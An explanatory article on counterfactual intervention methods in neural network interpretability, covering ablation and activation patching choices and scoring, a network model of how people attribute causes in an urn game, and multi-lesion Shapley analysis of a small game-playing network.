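# Counterfactual simulation of neural network states: estimating which internal units cause a prediction

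## How an alternative internal state is made and scored

Counterfactual simulation of neural network states is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a trained neural network are responsible for one of its outputs. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the value of an internal part, lets the rest of the computation proceed from the altered value, and compares the result with the original output. If the output changes, it depended on that part. The methods belong to interpretability research, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, and go by several partly overlapping names, including ablation, activation patching, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis. Some differences in procedure between them look minor but can change which parts of a network appear to matter.

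### The network as a causal model

A neural network takes in a list of numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or codes for pieces of words) and passes it through a series of layers. In the simplest design each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. The result goes on to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come out mostly right, and after that the weights stay as they are. In the notation that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the input x is layer 0 and each later layer is a function of the one before:

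a(0) = x, a(l) = f(l)(a(l−1)), output y = a(L).

Language models follow the same scheme with more elaborate layers. Most are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and alternate between attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of ordinary neurons called MLPs. The final layer produces a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the most probable token is the network's prediction for the next token.

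A unit here is any internal part of the network whose value a researcher can read and change, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in a layer's activity. Its activation is the value it takes on a given input. The actual run is the network's unaltered computation on the input under study.

All of this fits the formal definition of a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention replaces the mechanisms of chosen variables with constants and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. If the dependencies contain no loops, each intervention determines a single value for every variable. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) had already described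 feedforward networks in these terms. The neurons are the variables, the functions computed at each layer are the mechanisms, and outside random factors determine the input. A network with feedback connections also fits the definition once its steps are laid out in time order.

A researcher can stop a neural network's computation halfway, set any unit to any value, and recompute the later layers exactly, whereas an economist cannot rerun a recession with a different interest rate. As Geiger and colleagues point out, we already know, in a sense, all the low-level causal facts about such a system. But those facts amount to a list of millions of multiplications, and we still lack a description at a level that a person can follow.

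A teaching example from Stanford AI Lab uses overwriting to test the guess that L3, a hidden neuron in a small network that correctly adds three numbers, holds the sum of the first two. The network outputs 9 for the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 15 for the inputs 4, 5, 6. The test records L3's activation during the second run, then repeats the first run with that activation written into L3. If the guess is right, L3 now holds 4 + 5 while the third number is still 5, so the output should be 14. An output of 14 is evidence for the guess, and agreement on all inputs would establish it. If overwriting another neuron, L2, in the same way never changes an output, L2 plays no causal part.

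### Why correlation is not enough

Recording activations over many inputs and looking for units that vary with the answer takes less compute than overwriting units, but it can't distinguish units that cause the answer from units that only correlate with it. Researchers often look for such correlations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's activations. Suppose two neurons receive the same weights from the layer below, and so always have the same value, but the output layer gives one a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 0. Both correlate equally with the output, but overwriting the second has no effect on it.

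Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request. If a layer's activations predict refusal accurately, the layer may cause refusal, or an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both. Observation alone cannot distinguish the two cases. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes a similar problem in work on image models that count objects, where a property can become readable at one depth and have a causal effect at another. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supported. They caution that verbs like "encodes" may just be disciplinary habit.

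### Choosing the unit and the replacement value

In every study of this kind, researchers choose which unit to change, what value to give it, whether to change one unit or several at once, and how to score the result.

The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in choosing which unit to use. Whole layers and attention heads are few and easy to search, but each may do many things. Single neurons are finer-grained, but the properties people care about often correspond instead to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons' activations. Finding a direction usually requires training an extra component, which may learn patterns of its own.

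The researcher overwrites the activation with a replacement value, the simplest of which is zero. Mueller and colleagues call zeroing not entirely principled, since a neuron's usual activation may be far from zero and the later layers may never otherwise receive a zero. Mean replacement uses the unit's average activation over task examples or general text. Noise replacement adds a random number to the actual value, commonly with a spread of three times the unit's standard deviation. Some studies instead fit a constant by optimisation. Ablation is the usual word for overwriting a unit with a value that carries no information about the current input.

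In donor-input replacement, or activation patching, the researcher runs the network on another input, the donor, and copies the unit's activation from that run into the run under study. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to illustrate how the choice of donor determines which units the method finds. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the units that deal with the landmark, while copying from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that store the language of the prompt. The method misses units that handle whatever the two prompts share, because their activations barely differ. With a random donor, the method loses this precision and comes close to mean replacement.

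Mueller and colleagues compare constants and donor pairs in terms of recall and precision. Replacing activations with a constant finds any unit that affects the output, whether or not it is relevant to the task. When the task is to choose between "is" and "are", zeroing a neuron that detects the word "dog" may well lower the probability of the right verb, but we learn nothing general about grammatical agreement from that neuron. A donor pair such as "The key" and "The keys" isolates units sensitive to number but misses any others the task requires.

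A two-unit network makes the dependence on the replacement value easy to check by hand. Let the output be

y = h1 + 2·h2,

and let h1 = 3 and h2 = 1 on the input in question, so that y = 5. Over many inputs h1 averages 2.9 and h2 averages 0. The importance of a unit is the drop in y when its activation is replaced. The last row of the table uses a donor input on which h1 is 3 and h2 is −1.

| Replacement | y after changing h1 | Importance of h1 | y after changing h2 | Importance of h2 |
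|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Donor input | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

h1 is more important than h2 when each is replaced with zero, but h2 is twenty times as important as h1 when each is replaced with its average. In a linear network like this one, a unit's importance is its weight times the gap between its actual value and its replacement value, and h1 is close to 2.9 on nearly every input. Zeroing h1 therefore measures the loss of a large, almost constant contribution, while using its average keeps that contribution and measures only what is particular to this input. Both results are correct, so the claim that "h1 is important" is ambiguous unless it specifies the replacement value.

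Real networks show the same sensitivity. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". An earlier analysis, much of it by hand, had identified a circuit for this task, a subset of units that together perform it. Zhang and Nanda disturbed the second "John" either by adding noise or by swapping in the other name, then counted which of the circuit's attention heads stood out. With probability as the score, three of the four heads in one class stood out under the swap and two under noise. In another class of two heads, one stood out under noise and neither did under the swap.

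### One unit or several

Most searches begin by changing units one at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that patching needs a separate pass through the network for every component tested, which is why researchers working on large models often use faster approximations. Testing every combination of units would take far more passes, because a layer with n neurons has 2^n subsets, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in an earlier version of *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. At n = 100, there are more than 10^30 subsets.

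Changing one unit at a time would be enough if effects added up. They do in the example above, where zeroing both units takes y from 5 to 0, a drop equal to 3 + 2. Now change the formula to "y is the larger of h1 and 3·h2" and keep the same activations, so that y is 3. Zeroing either unit alone leaves y at 3, but zeroing both brings it to 0. Because each unit is sufficient for the outcome, which is called overdetermination, a search that changes one unit at a time assigns zero importance to both. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore separate exploratory work, which changes single units in turn to form a hypothesis, from confirmatory work, which changes many units together (typically everything outside a proposed circuit) and checks that the behaviour remains.

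### Scoring the change

Whatever the replacement, the basic quantity is a difference between two runs. Write m(x) for the chosen score on input x in the actual run, and m(x | do(h = r)) for the same score after setting unit h to the replacement value r and recomputing everything downstream. The "do" is standard notation for an intervention. The effect on one input is m(x) − m(x | do(h = r)), which the causal literature calls the indirect effect, because it captures the influence that the input exerts on the output by way of that unit. Averaging over N inputs gives

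average effect of h = (1/N) · Σ [ m(x) − m(x | do(h = r)) ].

When r comes from donor inputs, it varies from one x to the next. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a reported effect as an average over a population of intervention tests. A different set of prompts or donors gives a different population and possibly a different number. Averaging can also hide effects. If m is the raw output y and r is the unit's average, the positive and negative effects in the two-unit linear network cancel exactly over the data, and both units score zero. To avoid this, researchers average the absolute size of the change, or choose a score that gives the sign a fixed meaning, such as support for the right answer.

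For language models, these scores are the common ones:

- Probability: the softmax probability of one chosen answer.
- Logit difference: the logit of one answer minus that of a rival, for instance logit("Mary") − logit("John").
- KL divergence: the distance between the full output distribution P of the actual run and the distribution Q of the altered run, Σ P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)) over all tokens t. It is zero when the two are identical and never negative.
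- Answer flip: 1 if the top answer changes, 0 if it does not.
- Accuracy: the share of inputs on which the top answer is correct.

Probability is intuitive, but Heimersheim and Nanda observe that adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Probability also cannot fall below zero, so a harmful head can be hard to detect when the probability is already low. Two heads in GPT-2 small make the correct name less likely, and Zhang and Nanda looked for them by disturbing the sentence and then restoring single heads to their original activations. In the disturbed run, the correct name, "Mary", had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and missed their importance threshold of −0.027, although logit difference did detect it.

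*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives another reason to use logit difference: the effect of a unit that promotes every name equally cancels out in the subtraction. But logit difference can mislead. A disturbed network often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a change that merely damages the network and flattens all its outputs looks like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest also checking the logits of the individual answers. They recommend computing several scores, and trust logit difference the most where these disagree. They advise against using flips and accuracy for exploration, because a unit may contribute substantially without pushing the output across the threshold, and the unit that happens to push it across is then credited with the whole effect.

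### The network's prediction and the correct answer

A score also needs a target outcome, which can be either the network's prediction or the correct answer. These match when the network is right, but when it is wrong, the same change to its internal state can raise the score for one target and lower it for the other.

In the earlier example, y = h1 + 2·h2, and we can assume the network answers "yes" when y exceeds 4. On our input y is 5, so it answers "yes". If the correct answer is "no", setting h2 to its average corrects the error by lowering y to 3. So h2 was decisive for the network's prediction but lowered its accuracy. A study that measures only a unit's effect on the correct answer may record such a unit as unhelpful or miss it, even though the unit can matter greatly for the wrong prediction.

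KL divergence from the actual run compares outputs with the network's own prediction, even if that prediction was wrong, while accuracy compares them with the correct answer. Probability and logit difference use whichever answer the researcher chooses. For their experiments on factual recall, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts on which GPT-2 XL, the largest model of its series, averaged 49.0% accuracy. On about half of such prompts, a score based on the correct answer therefore tracks an answer the network did not predict. The effects it measures are real, but they are effects on the support for the correct answer and do not explain why the network made its prediction.

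### Removal and restoration

The experiment can run in either of two directions. In a removal test, the researcher starts from the actual run, changes the unit, and checks whether the outcome is lost. If it is, the unit's activation was necessary to maintain the outcome, given everything else in that run. In a restoration test, the researcher first disturbs the run, usually by altering the input, then puts the unit's actual value back and checks whether the outcome returns. If it does, that value was sufficient to restore the outcome. Heimersheim and Nanda call these tests "noising" and "denoising" and stress that they are not symmetric.

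Their example uses three units, A, B and C, where C depends on A and B. If C is active only when both A and B are, changing any of the three destroys the outcome, so removal tests identify all of them. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still disturbed, and only restoring C brings the outcome back. If C is instead active when either A or B is, restoring any one of the three brings the outcome back, but removing A or B alone has no effect. Using only one kind of test will therefore miss units in one of these arrangements.

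A restored activation already contains the results of earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head, which carries "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron that responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the neuron depended on the head in the actual run. A successful restoration therefore identifies a point through which the relevant information passes, but doesn't show how much of the computation happened before it.

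The available data can suggest which test to use. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for analysing reward models, which are networks that score candidate responses by how much people would like them. Preference data pair a better response with a worse one, so each pair supplies an input and a donor. Swapping their roles turns a removal test into a restoration test. The library reserves zeroing for cases where no such pair exists.

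*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities in a simplified single-block model. It also constructs pairs of inputs on which patching any single carrier of the information is sufficient, but ablating any single one shows none to be necessary. Joshi and colleagues note that a successful patch on a set of units is often reported as showing that those units are "the mechanism" for a behaviour, when other sets might have worked equally well. They regard running both tests as a step towards justifying such a claim. In their view, however, necessity on a particular input is a strictly counterfactual claim that needs more than an average over interventions, and uniqueness also requires ruling out alternative pathways.

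## A four-input network that samples states near the actual one

In the examples so far, a researcher picks a replacement value and changes a unit once. Another approach is to draw many alternative states at random, likely ones more often than unlikely ones, and score each unit by how closely the outcome follows it across those states. Cognitive scientists developed this approach as a theory of how people pick out the cause of an event. Konuk (2025), in *Causal explanations and continuous computation*, applies it to a neural network with only four inputs, so a reader can check most of the steps with a pocket calculator.

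Konuk computes the network's weights from a formula rather than training it on data. The network represents how a person pictures a situation. Its importance scores are therefore tested against people's judgements, since there is no independently known truth about which units mattered.

### Credit for covarying with the outcome

People say that lightning caused a forest fire and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, in *Plural causes*, describe two patterns in such choices. People tend to credit the least expected of several events if the outcome needed all of them, and the most expected if any one of them would have been enough.

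A removal test can't reproduce either preference. If events A and B both happen, it scores them equally, whether the rule is "A and B" or "A or B". The events differ only in how often they happen.

Theories by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) and by Quillien and Lucas (2023) use samples of imagined situations. In each sample, an event keeps its actual value with probability s, the stability parameter, and otherwise takes a value drawn at random according to how often each value usually occurs. The causal rule then determines the outcome. For simple rules, Quillien and Lucas score an event by its correlation with the outcome across the samples.

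As an example, let A happen with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9, independently, and set s to zero. Under "A and B" the outcome E has probability 0.09, so

cov(A, E) = P(A and E) − P(A)·P(E) = 0.09 − 0.1·0.09 = 0.081,

corr(A, E) = 0.081 / √(0.1·0.9 · 0.09·0.91) ≈ 0.94.

For B, the covariance is 0.09 − 0.9·0.09 = 0.009 and the correlation is about 0.10. Under "A or B", E has probability 0.91 and the two covariances swap, so the correlation is about 0.10 for A and 0.94 for B.

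Icard, Kominsky and Knobe combine two scores that resemble the removal and restoration tests. Necessity is the probability that taking the event out of the actual situation also removes the outcome. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the event produces the outcome, across imagined situations that have neither. The final score is P(event) × sufficiency + (1 − P(event)) × necessity, so necessity dominates for rare events and sufficiency for common ones. On the same example, the two theories agree about which event deserves the credit:

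| Rule | Event | Correlation with the outcome | Necessity and sufficiency combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A (rare) | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| A and B | B (common) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| A or B | A (rare) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A or B | B (common) | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Both theories depend only on which combinations of events produce the outcome, so logically equivalent ways of writing the rule get the same scores. Konuk argues that people's judgements also depend on how they represent the rule, and uses a network to add the structure of that representation.

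### One hidden unit for each route

The main example is a game with four urns, A to D. A player draws one ball from each and wins if the balls from A and B are both coloured, or if the balls from C and D are both coloured. A coloured ball sets an input to 1 and a white ball sets it to −1.

Konuk first writes the rule as a logic program with two lines, each giving a sufficient condition for the outcome E. The first condition is A and B, and the second is C and D. An existing translation algorithm called CILP then builds a network with one hidden unit for each line. For a program of this size, every connection gets a weight of 3.2. Each hidden unit has a bias (a constant added to its summed input) of −2.93, and the output unit has a bias of +2.93.

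If A and B are both coloured, their hidden unit receives 3.2 + 3.2 − 2.93 = 3.47. If only one is coloured, it receives 3.2 − 3.2 − 2.93 = −2.93. Tanh maps these sums to nearly 1 and nearly −1, so the unit behaves like an "and". The output unit behaves like an "or" because its positive bias lets one active hidden unit make its sum positive.

The rule has the same truth table as "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)", so a network with four hidden units, one for each bracket, could also compute it. No experiment on the inputs and output alone could tell the two networks apart. Konuk prefers the two-route version on psychological grounds. Some theories of reasoning hold that people represent an "or" statement as a set of separate possibilities, and a person who wants to establish a win can stop as soon as they confirm one route.

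### Sampling by small steps

The sampler starts at the actual state, such as one in which the player has drawn four coloured balls and won. At each step it picks one input at random, proposes to flip it, and either accepts the flip or keeps the current state. The sequence is a Markov chain because the next state depends only on the present one. Konuk takes the one-flip rule from the mutation sampler of Davis and Rehder (2020) and adds a resistance to flips that would switch a hidden unit on or off.

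Two penalties control acceptance. The first is the negative logarithm of the probability of the input's value, so unusual values cost more. The second grows as the sum arriving at the hidden unit moves away from the unit's present value. If a proposal lowers the total penalty, the chain accepts it. Otherwise the chance of acceptance is e raised to minus the increase. For this network the formulas reduce to

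acceptance = min(1, h · P(new value) / P(old value)),

where h is about 0.40 if the flip would switch the hidden unit and about 1 if it wouldn't. The 0.40 comes from hidden-unit penalties of 0.03 before the flip and 2.98 after it. Konuk divides their difference by the weight, and e^(−2.95/3.2) is about 0.40.

In the experiment described below, the chances of a coloured ball from urns A to D were 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Putting them into the formula gives these acceptance probabilities:

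| Proposed flip | From four coloured balls | Once B has turned white |
|---|---|---|
| A to white | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| B to white | 1 | – |
| C to white | 1 | 1 |
| D to white | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The chain is likely to accept flipping B or C to white, because white is the normal draw from those urns. At first, it is unlikely to accept flipping A to white. Once B is white, the route through A and B is already closed, so flipping A no longer switches a hidden unit. The chance of accepting A's flip then more than doubles, while the chance for D, which is on the other route, stays the same.

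In Konuk's worked example, a party will be fun if all three guests in one group come, or all three in another. The host gave one guest, John, a 50% chance of coming. Everyone came, and the chain has a 0.43 probability of accepting a proposal to imagine the party without John. Konuk finds it easier to imagine one whole group missing than two guests from one group and one from the other, and the sampler reproduces this. Independent draws make the two situations equally common if the guests are equally likely to come, and the mutation sampler's one-flip rule doesn't by itself favour either. Konuk offers this grouping effect as an intuition, though, and reports no experiment on it.

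Konuk assumes that people take only a few steps, so the sampled states stay close to the actual one. One of the worked examples uses 20 samples. In a much longer chain, the later states would no longer depend on the starting state, although inputs that share a hidden unit would still tend to have the same value.

Every state in the chain comes from setting the inputs and recomputing everything above them, so the hidden units only take combinations of values that some draw of balls could produce. Overwriting a hidden unit directly, as ablation and activation patching do, can create combinations that are impossible for any draw.

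### Storing the results in the weights

Konuk uses each sampled state to adjust the network's weights, though one could instead simply compute the correlation between each input and the outcome. The adjustments use a modified version of layer-wise feedback propagation, a training method that Weber and colleagues published in 2025. The method gives the output a reward and passes it down layer by layer, in proportion to how much each unit contributed to the one above.

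In the simplest version, if two active inputs feed a unit through weights of 3 and 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its reward. The division breaks down when contributions nearly cancel. With weights of 3 and −2.99 the net input is 0.01, and the two shares grow to about 300 in size. Konuk therefore divides by the sum of the absolute contributions. The change to a connection with weight w, from a unit with activation a, is

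Δw = η · r · sign(z) · |w|·a / (sum of absolute contributions),

where η is the learning rate, and r and z are the reward and net input of the receiving unit.

The output's reward is its activation in the sampled state multiplied by its value in the actual state. If the player actually won, a sampled loss therefore gets a negative reward. This way, the updates serve to explain the win regardless of the sampled outcome.

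Take the state in which B has turned white and the other three balls are still coloured. The route through A and B is closed, the route through C and D is open, and the player still wins. With activations rounded to 1 or −1 and biases left out, the changes are:

| Connection | Change in weight |
|---|---|
| A-and-B unit to output | −0.5η |
| C-and-D unit to output | +0.5η |
| A to A-and-B unit | −0.25η |
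| B to A-and-B unit | +0.25η |
| C and D to C-and-D unit | +0.25η each |

When A is present and B is missing, B gains weight because its absence closed the route, and A loses weight because its presence didn't keep the route open. When both are present or both are missing, their connections change by the same amount. Over many samples, the input that is more often missing, here the rarer B, ends up with the stronger connection.

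The upper layer instead favours the route that is open more often. When the actual outcome is a win, the update strengthens the output connection of every open route and weakens that of every closed one. In independent draws, the route through C and D is open 18% of the time and the route through A and B 7%. The network therefore favours rarer events within a route, where every event is necessary, and the more common route when either route is sufficient. These two preferences match the two regularities in people's judgements.

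### Reading off the scores

Konuk calculates the importance scores by returning the inputs to their actual values, keeping the updated weights, and applying layer-wise relevance propagation. Bach and colleagues introduced this method in 2015 to explain deep neural networks' predictions. It assigns the output a fixed amount of relevance and divides it among the units below in proportion to their contributions. For a win, Konuk counts only positive contributions. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the inputs' shares add up to the full amount, much as Shapley values divide a joint result among its contributors.

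In an example with three urns, the player wins with at least two coloured balls, so the routes to a win are AB, AC and BC. The chances of a coloured ball are 0.05 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.95 for C. After the updates, the weights from the three routes to the output are roughly 3, 4 and 5, which gives the routes relevance of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42. Within each route, the rarer input has a weight of 4 and the more common one has a weight of 3, so the rarer input receives four sevenths of the route's relevance. The totals are 0.333 for A, 0.345 for B and 0.321 for C. B, the urn with the middle probability, ranks first by a small margin, and it also ranks first in people's ratings.

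This readout involves no further intervention, and the sampler's interventions affect the scores only through the weights they have altered. With four coloured balls in the two-route game, a removal test gives every urn zero because the win is overdetermined, while the relevance method gives all four a positive share. If C is white and the player wins through A and B, urn D gets no relevance because its route is closed. Other theories need a separate definition of cause to exclude D, typically one based on whether the outcome would depend on D under some contingency.

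People also explain outcomes by naming several causes together. For a set of causes S, Konuk defines the score as

κ(S) = (sum of the relevance of the causes in S) / (number of separate routes + number of idle causes).

Separate routes are active paths to the output that share no connection, and an idle cause has no active path. Suppose each of the four urns has relevance 0.25. "A and B" scores 0.5/1 = 0.5, because both urns act through the same hidden unit. "B and C" scores 0.5/2 = 0.25, and "A, B and C" scores 0.75/2 = 0.375. Adding C to "A and B" lowers the score even though it adds relevance.

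In the network with four hidden units, A and B together feed all four, while B and C feed only three. With the same relevance, "A and B" would score 0.5/4 = 0.125 and "B and C" 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17. The preference for same-route pairs would reverse, although both networks compute the same rule. So the prediction that same-route pairs do better depends on Konuk's assumption about how people store the rule.

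### What people said about the urns

Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas collected the human judgements in two online experiments. Participants first played ten rounds of a game to learn its rule and the contents of the urns. They then watched a fictitious player, John, and used a scale from 1 to 9 to rate statements such as the claim that John won because he drew colored balls from urns A and B.

The first experiment used the game with three urns and the win with three coloured balls. The researchers recruited 400 people and analysed the answers of the 356 who passed the comprehension check. Among single urns, the middle-probability urn got the highest ratings, and ratings for the low- and high-probability urns did not differ significantly. Among pairs, participants rated "middle and high" significantly above "low and middle". If they had judged a pair by adding or averaging the ratings of its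 two urns, these pairs should have received about the same rating.

The correlation theory predicts this because most wins in the game come from the middle and high urns. In independent draws, having both middle and high correlates with winning at about 0.95, compared with 0.16 for low and middle. The researchers fitted both earlier theories to the data, treating each pair as a single event that happens when both of its members do. For the pairs alone, predictions from Quillien and Lucas's model correlated with mean ratings at 0.83 and predictions from Icard, Kominsky and Knobe's model at 0.80, while averaging the single ratings gave a correlation of −0.65. Across all the questions except the one about all three urns, the two models' correlations were only 0.54 and 0.24, respectively.

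The second experiment used the four-urn game, with one colour for urns A and B and another for C and D. After exclusions, 311 participants each judged two wins and two losses. When all four balls were coloured, pairs on the same route had an average rating of 7.02, compared with 4.90 for pairs that crossed routes. B and C were the highest-rated single urns, but "B and C" was rated well below "A and B" and "C and D". The earlier models did not capture this well, with correlations of 0.45 for Quillien and Lucas's model and −0.18 for the other.

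In the second winning round, John drew a white ball from C, so D played no part in the win. All but 51 participants gave "A and B" the maximum rating, and 171 gave D the minimum. Explanations that added D to a real cause received intermediate ratings. Konuk's formula gives the same ordering because adding a factor that played no part leaves the numerator unchanged and increases the denominator by one.

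Konuk and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possible explanation for the same-route preference. Balls on the same route also had the same colour, so people may have preferred to group things that look alike. Giving the two urns on a route different colours would distinguish between the two explanations.

### The reversed pattern for losses

For a loss with four white balls, the earlier models predict that people will credit the urns most likely to give a white ball, B and C. One white ball on each route is enough to lose, and people usually favour the common event when any of several would be enough. Participants instead gave higher ratings to A and D, where a white ball was unusual. They also stopped preferring same-route pairs, whose mean rating (6.37) did not differ significantly from that of crossing pairs (6.19). They rated sets of three higher than pairs (7.37 against 6.25), even though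 two white balls, one on each route, guarantee a loss. The two earlier models' predictions correlated negatively with the mean ratings (−0.38 and −0.42).

Konuk and colleagues suggest that people judge causes using an overly strong definition of losing, in which every ball is white. They compare this with ordinary language, where "the boys didn't do their homework" usually means that none of them did. They added a parameter for how often people use this definition, and its best-fitting value was 0.77 in both models. The correlations for this round rose to 0.82 and 0.87. For the other losing round, in which only C gave a coloured ball, they rose from 0.34 and 0.52 to 0.94 and 0.99.

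These are large improvements, but the researchers introduced the parameter after seeing the pattern and fitted it to the same judgements. They did not preregister either experiment. Adding the parameter raised the better model's correlation over all four rounds from 0.26 to 0.67. The better model with the parameter was also the only version to beat a constant prediction on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

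In the dissertation, Konuk explains the losses differently. The logic program only has conditions for winning, so a loss is a failure to prove a win, and establishing it requires checking both routes. Konuk represents this step with an extra connection through which all the relevance for a loss must pass. Because every path shares that connection, the number of separate routes is always one. Crossing routes is therefore not penalised, and naming more causes raises the score. Konuk attributes the preference for unusual white balls to the weight updates in the lower layer, which favour rare events and dominate when both routes have to fail.

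The colour explanation also fits part of this result, since the same-route preference disappears in the round with four white balls, where the drawn balls no longer differ in colour between the routes. The explanation doesn't account for why people favoured the unusual white balls.

The correlations above are all for the two earlier models and their extensions. Konuk claims that the network accounts for the ratings much better than existing models do, with fewer fitted parameters. A short summary of the dissertation calls the fit "excellent" but gives no figure. Even a good fit to ratings from one experiment would be weak evidence for the whole procedure, because the sampler, the updates, the readout and the division all affect the final score. A stronger test would be to remove these parts one at a time to see which ones the fit depends on.

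### From a compiled network to a trained one

Two parts of the procedure already work on trained networks. Relevance propagation was designed for them, and Konuk cites results in which feedback propagation trained networks about as well as the standard gradient method on benchmark tasks. The sampler would be harder to transfer, because flipping an urn from coloured to white always gives another legitimate draw, but replacing one word in a sentence may produce nonsense. A researcher would need to propose sensible neighbouring inputs and estimate how common each one is.

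The resistance to switching hidden units is also hard to apply to a trained network. Konuk built the network from the rule and so knows what each hidden unit stands for. In a trained network, the researcher is usually trying to find the important units, so a sampler that protects them would need part of the answer in advance. Counting routes is difficult too, because when every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, an input can reach the output through almost all of them. The number of paths is then a poor guide to how many separate mechanisms there are.

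Updating the weights makes sense in a theory of human thought, because reflecting on an event may change how a person thinks about it later. But if the goal is to explain an existing model's prediction, updating the weights means the final scores describe an altered network. Keeping the weights fixed and measuring how the outcome covaries with each unit across the sampled states would avoid this. That method would be closer to Quillien and Lucas's theory than to Konuk's.

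A trained network would also need a different test. In the compiled network, A and B start with identical weights, and swapping them doesn't change the computation. People's preference for B therefore reflects how rarely that urn gives a coloured ball. A score that matches human ratings may help a user who wants to know what was unusual about an input. But it can rank two interchangeable units differently, so a researcher who wants to know which units carry out the computation would have to check it against interventions on the network.

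## Lesioning every combination of units in a game-playing network

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from the abilities that patients or animals lose after damage to it. They usually test one region at a time, which can mislead them. In the Sprague effect, first described in cats, one lesion disrupts a behaviour and a second lesion elsewhere partly or fully restores it. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied such effects in a small artificial network, where they could lesion any set of parts and then inspect the network to explain the results.

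Fakhar and Hilgetag were following a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor of a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which games it could still boot. Some transistors were necessary for particular games, even though each one carries out only a simple function unrelated to any specific game. Fakhar and Hilgetag wanted to know whether lesioning several parts together would be more informative.

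### A network that plays Space Invaders

In the arcade game Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens and tries not to get hit. A separate network compressed each frame to six numbers. The network under study received two frames at a time, because one frame doesn't show which way a laser beam is moving. It therefore had 12 input neurons. It also had six output neurons, one for each possible action.

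Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved this network with NEAT, an algorithm that mutates and recombines both the wiring and the weights and keeps the variants that score best. The resulting network had 19 neurons and 51 connections. It was a weak player, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. But it had learned something, because its score fell to 175 when the researchers fed it noise and to 129 when they shuffled its weights.

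Lesioning a connection meant setting its output to zero, and lesioning a neuron meant cutting all its incoming and outgoing connections. The other weights stayed fixed, so the network couldn't adapt to the damage. The target outcome was the game score, which measures success at the task and doesn't explain any particular move.

### What single lesions found

Removing either input neuron −1 or input neuron −9 seriously harmed performance. Removing any other single neuron usually made little difference, though removing neuron 4 or neuron −5 improved the score.

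Lesioning the loop from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than lesioning any other connection. But removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that loop, did no harm.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activity. Lesions that changed the correlations more also made the network lose more points, which appeared to support the single-lesion ranking. But both measures came from single lesions, and the changes in correlation were unrelated to the scores that the researchers later obtained from joint lesions.

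### Dividing the score among the units

For joint lesions they used the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, had already adapted it to lesion data. Let N be the set of all n units and v(S) the score when only the units in S are intact. The Shapley value of unit i is

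φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what the unit adds to a network in which only S is intact. The first is the proportion of all n! orderings in which exactly the units of S come before i. The whole expression is therefore the average gain from unit i when a researcher starts with every unit lesioned and restores them in a random order.

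A unit that never changes the score gets a value of zero, and two interchangeable units get equal values. If a score is the sum of two other scores, each unit's value is the sum of its values for those two scores. The values of all units add up to v(N) minus the score of the fully lesioned network. No other rule for assigning values has all four properties. Fakhar and Hilgetag treat the values as shares of the 337 points, so a unit with a value of 80 would account for nearly a quarter of the performance. This is strictly correct only if the fully lesioned network scores zero.

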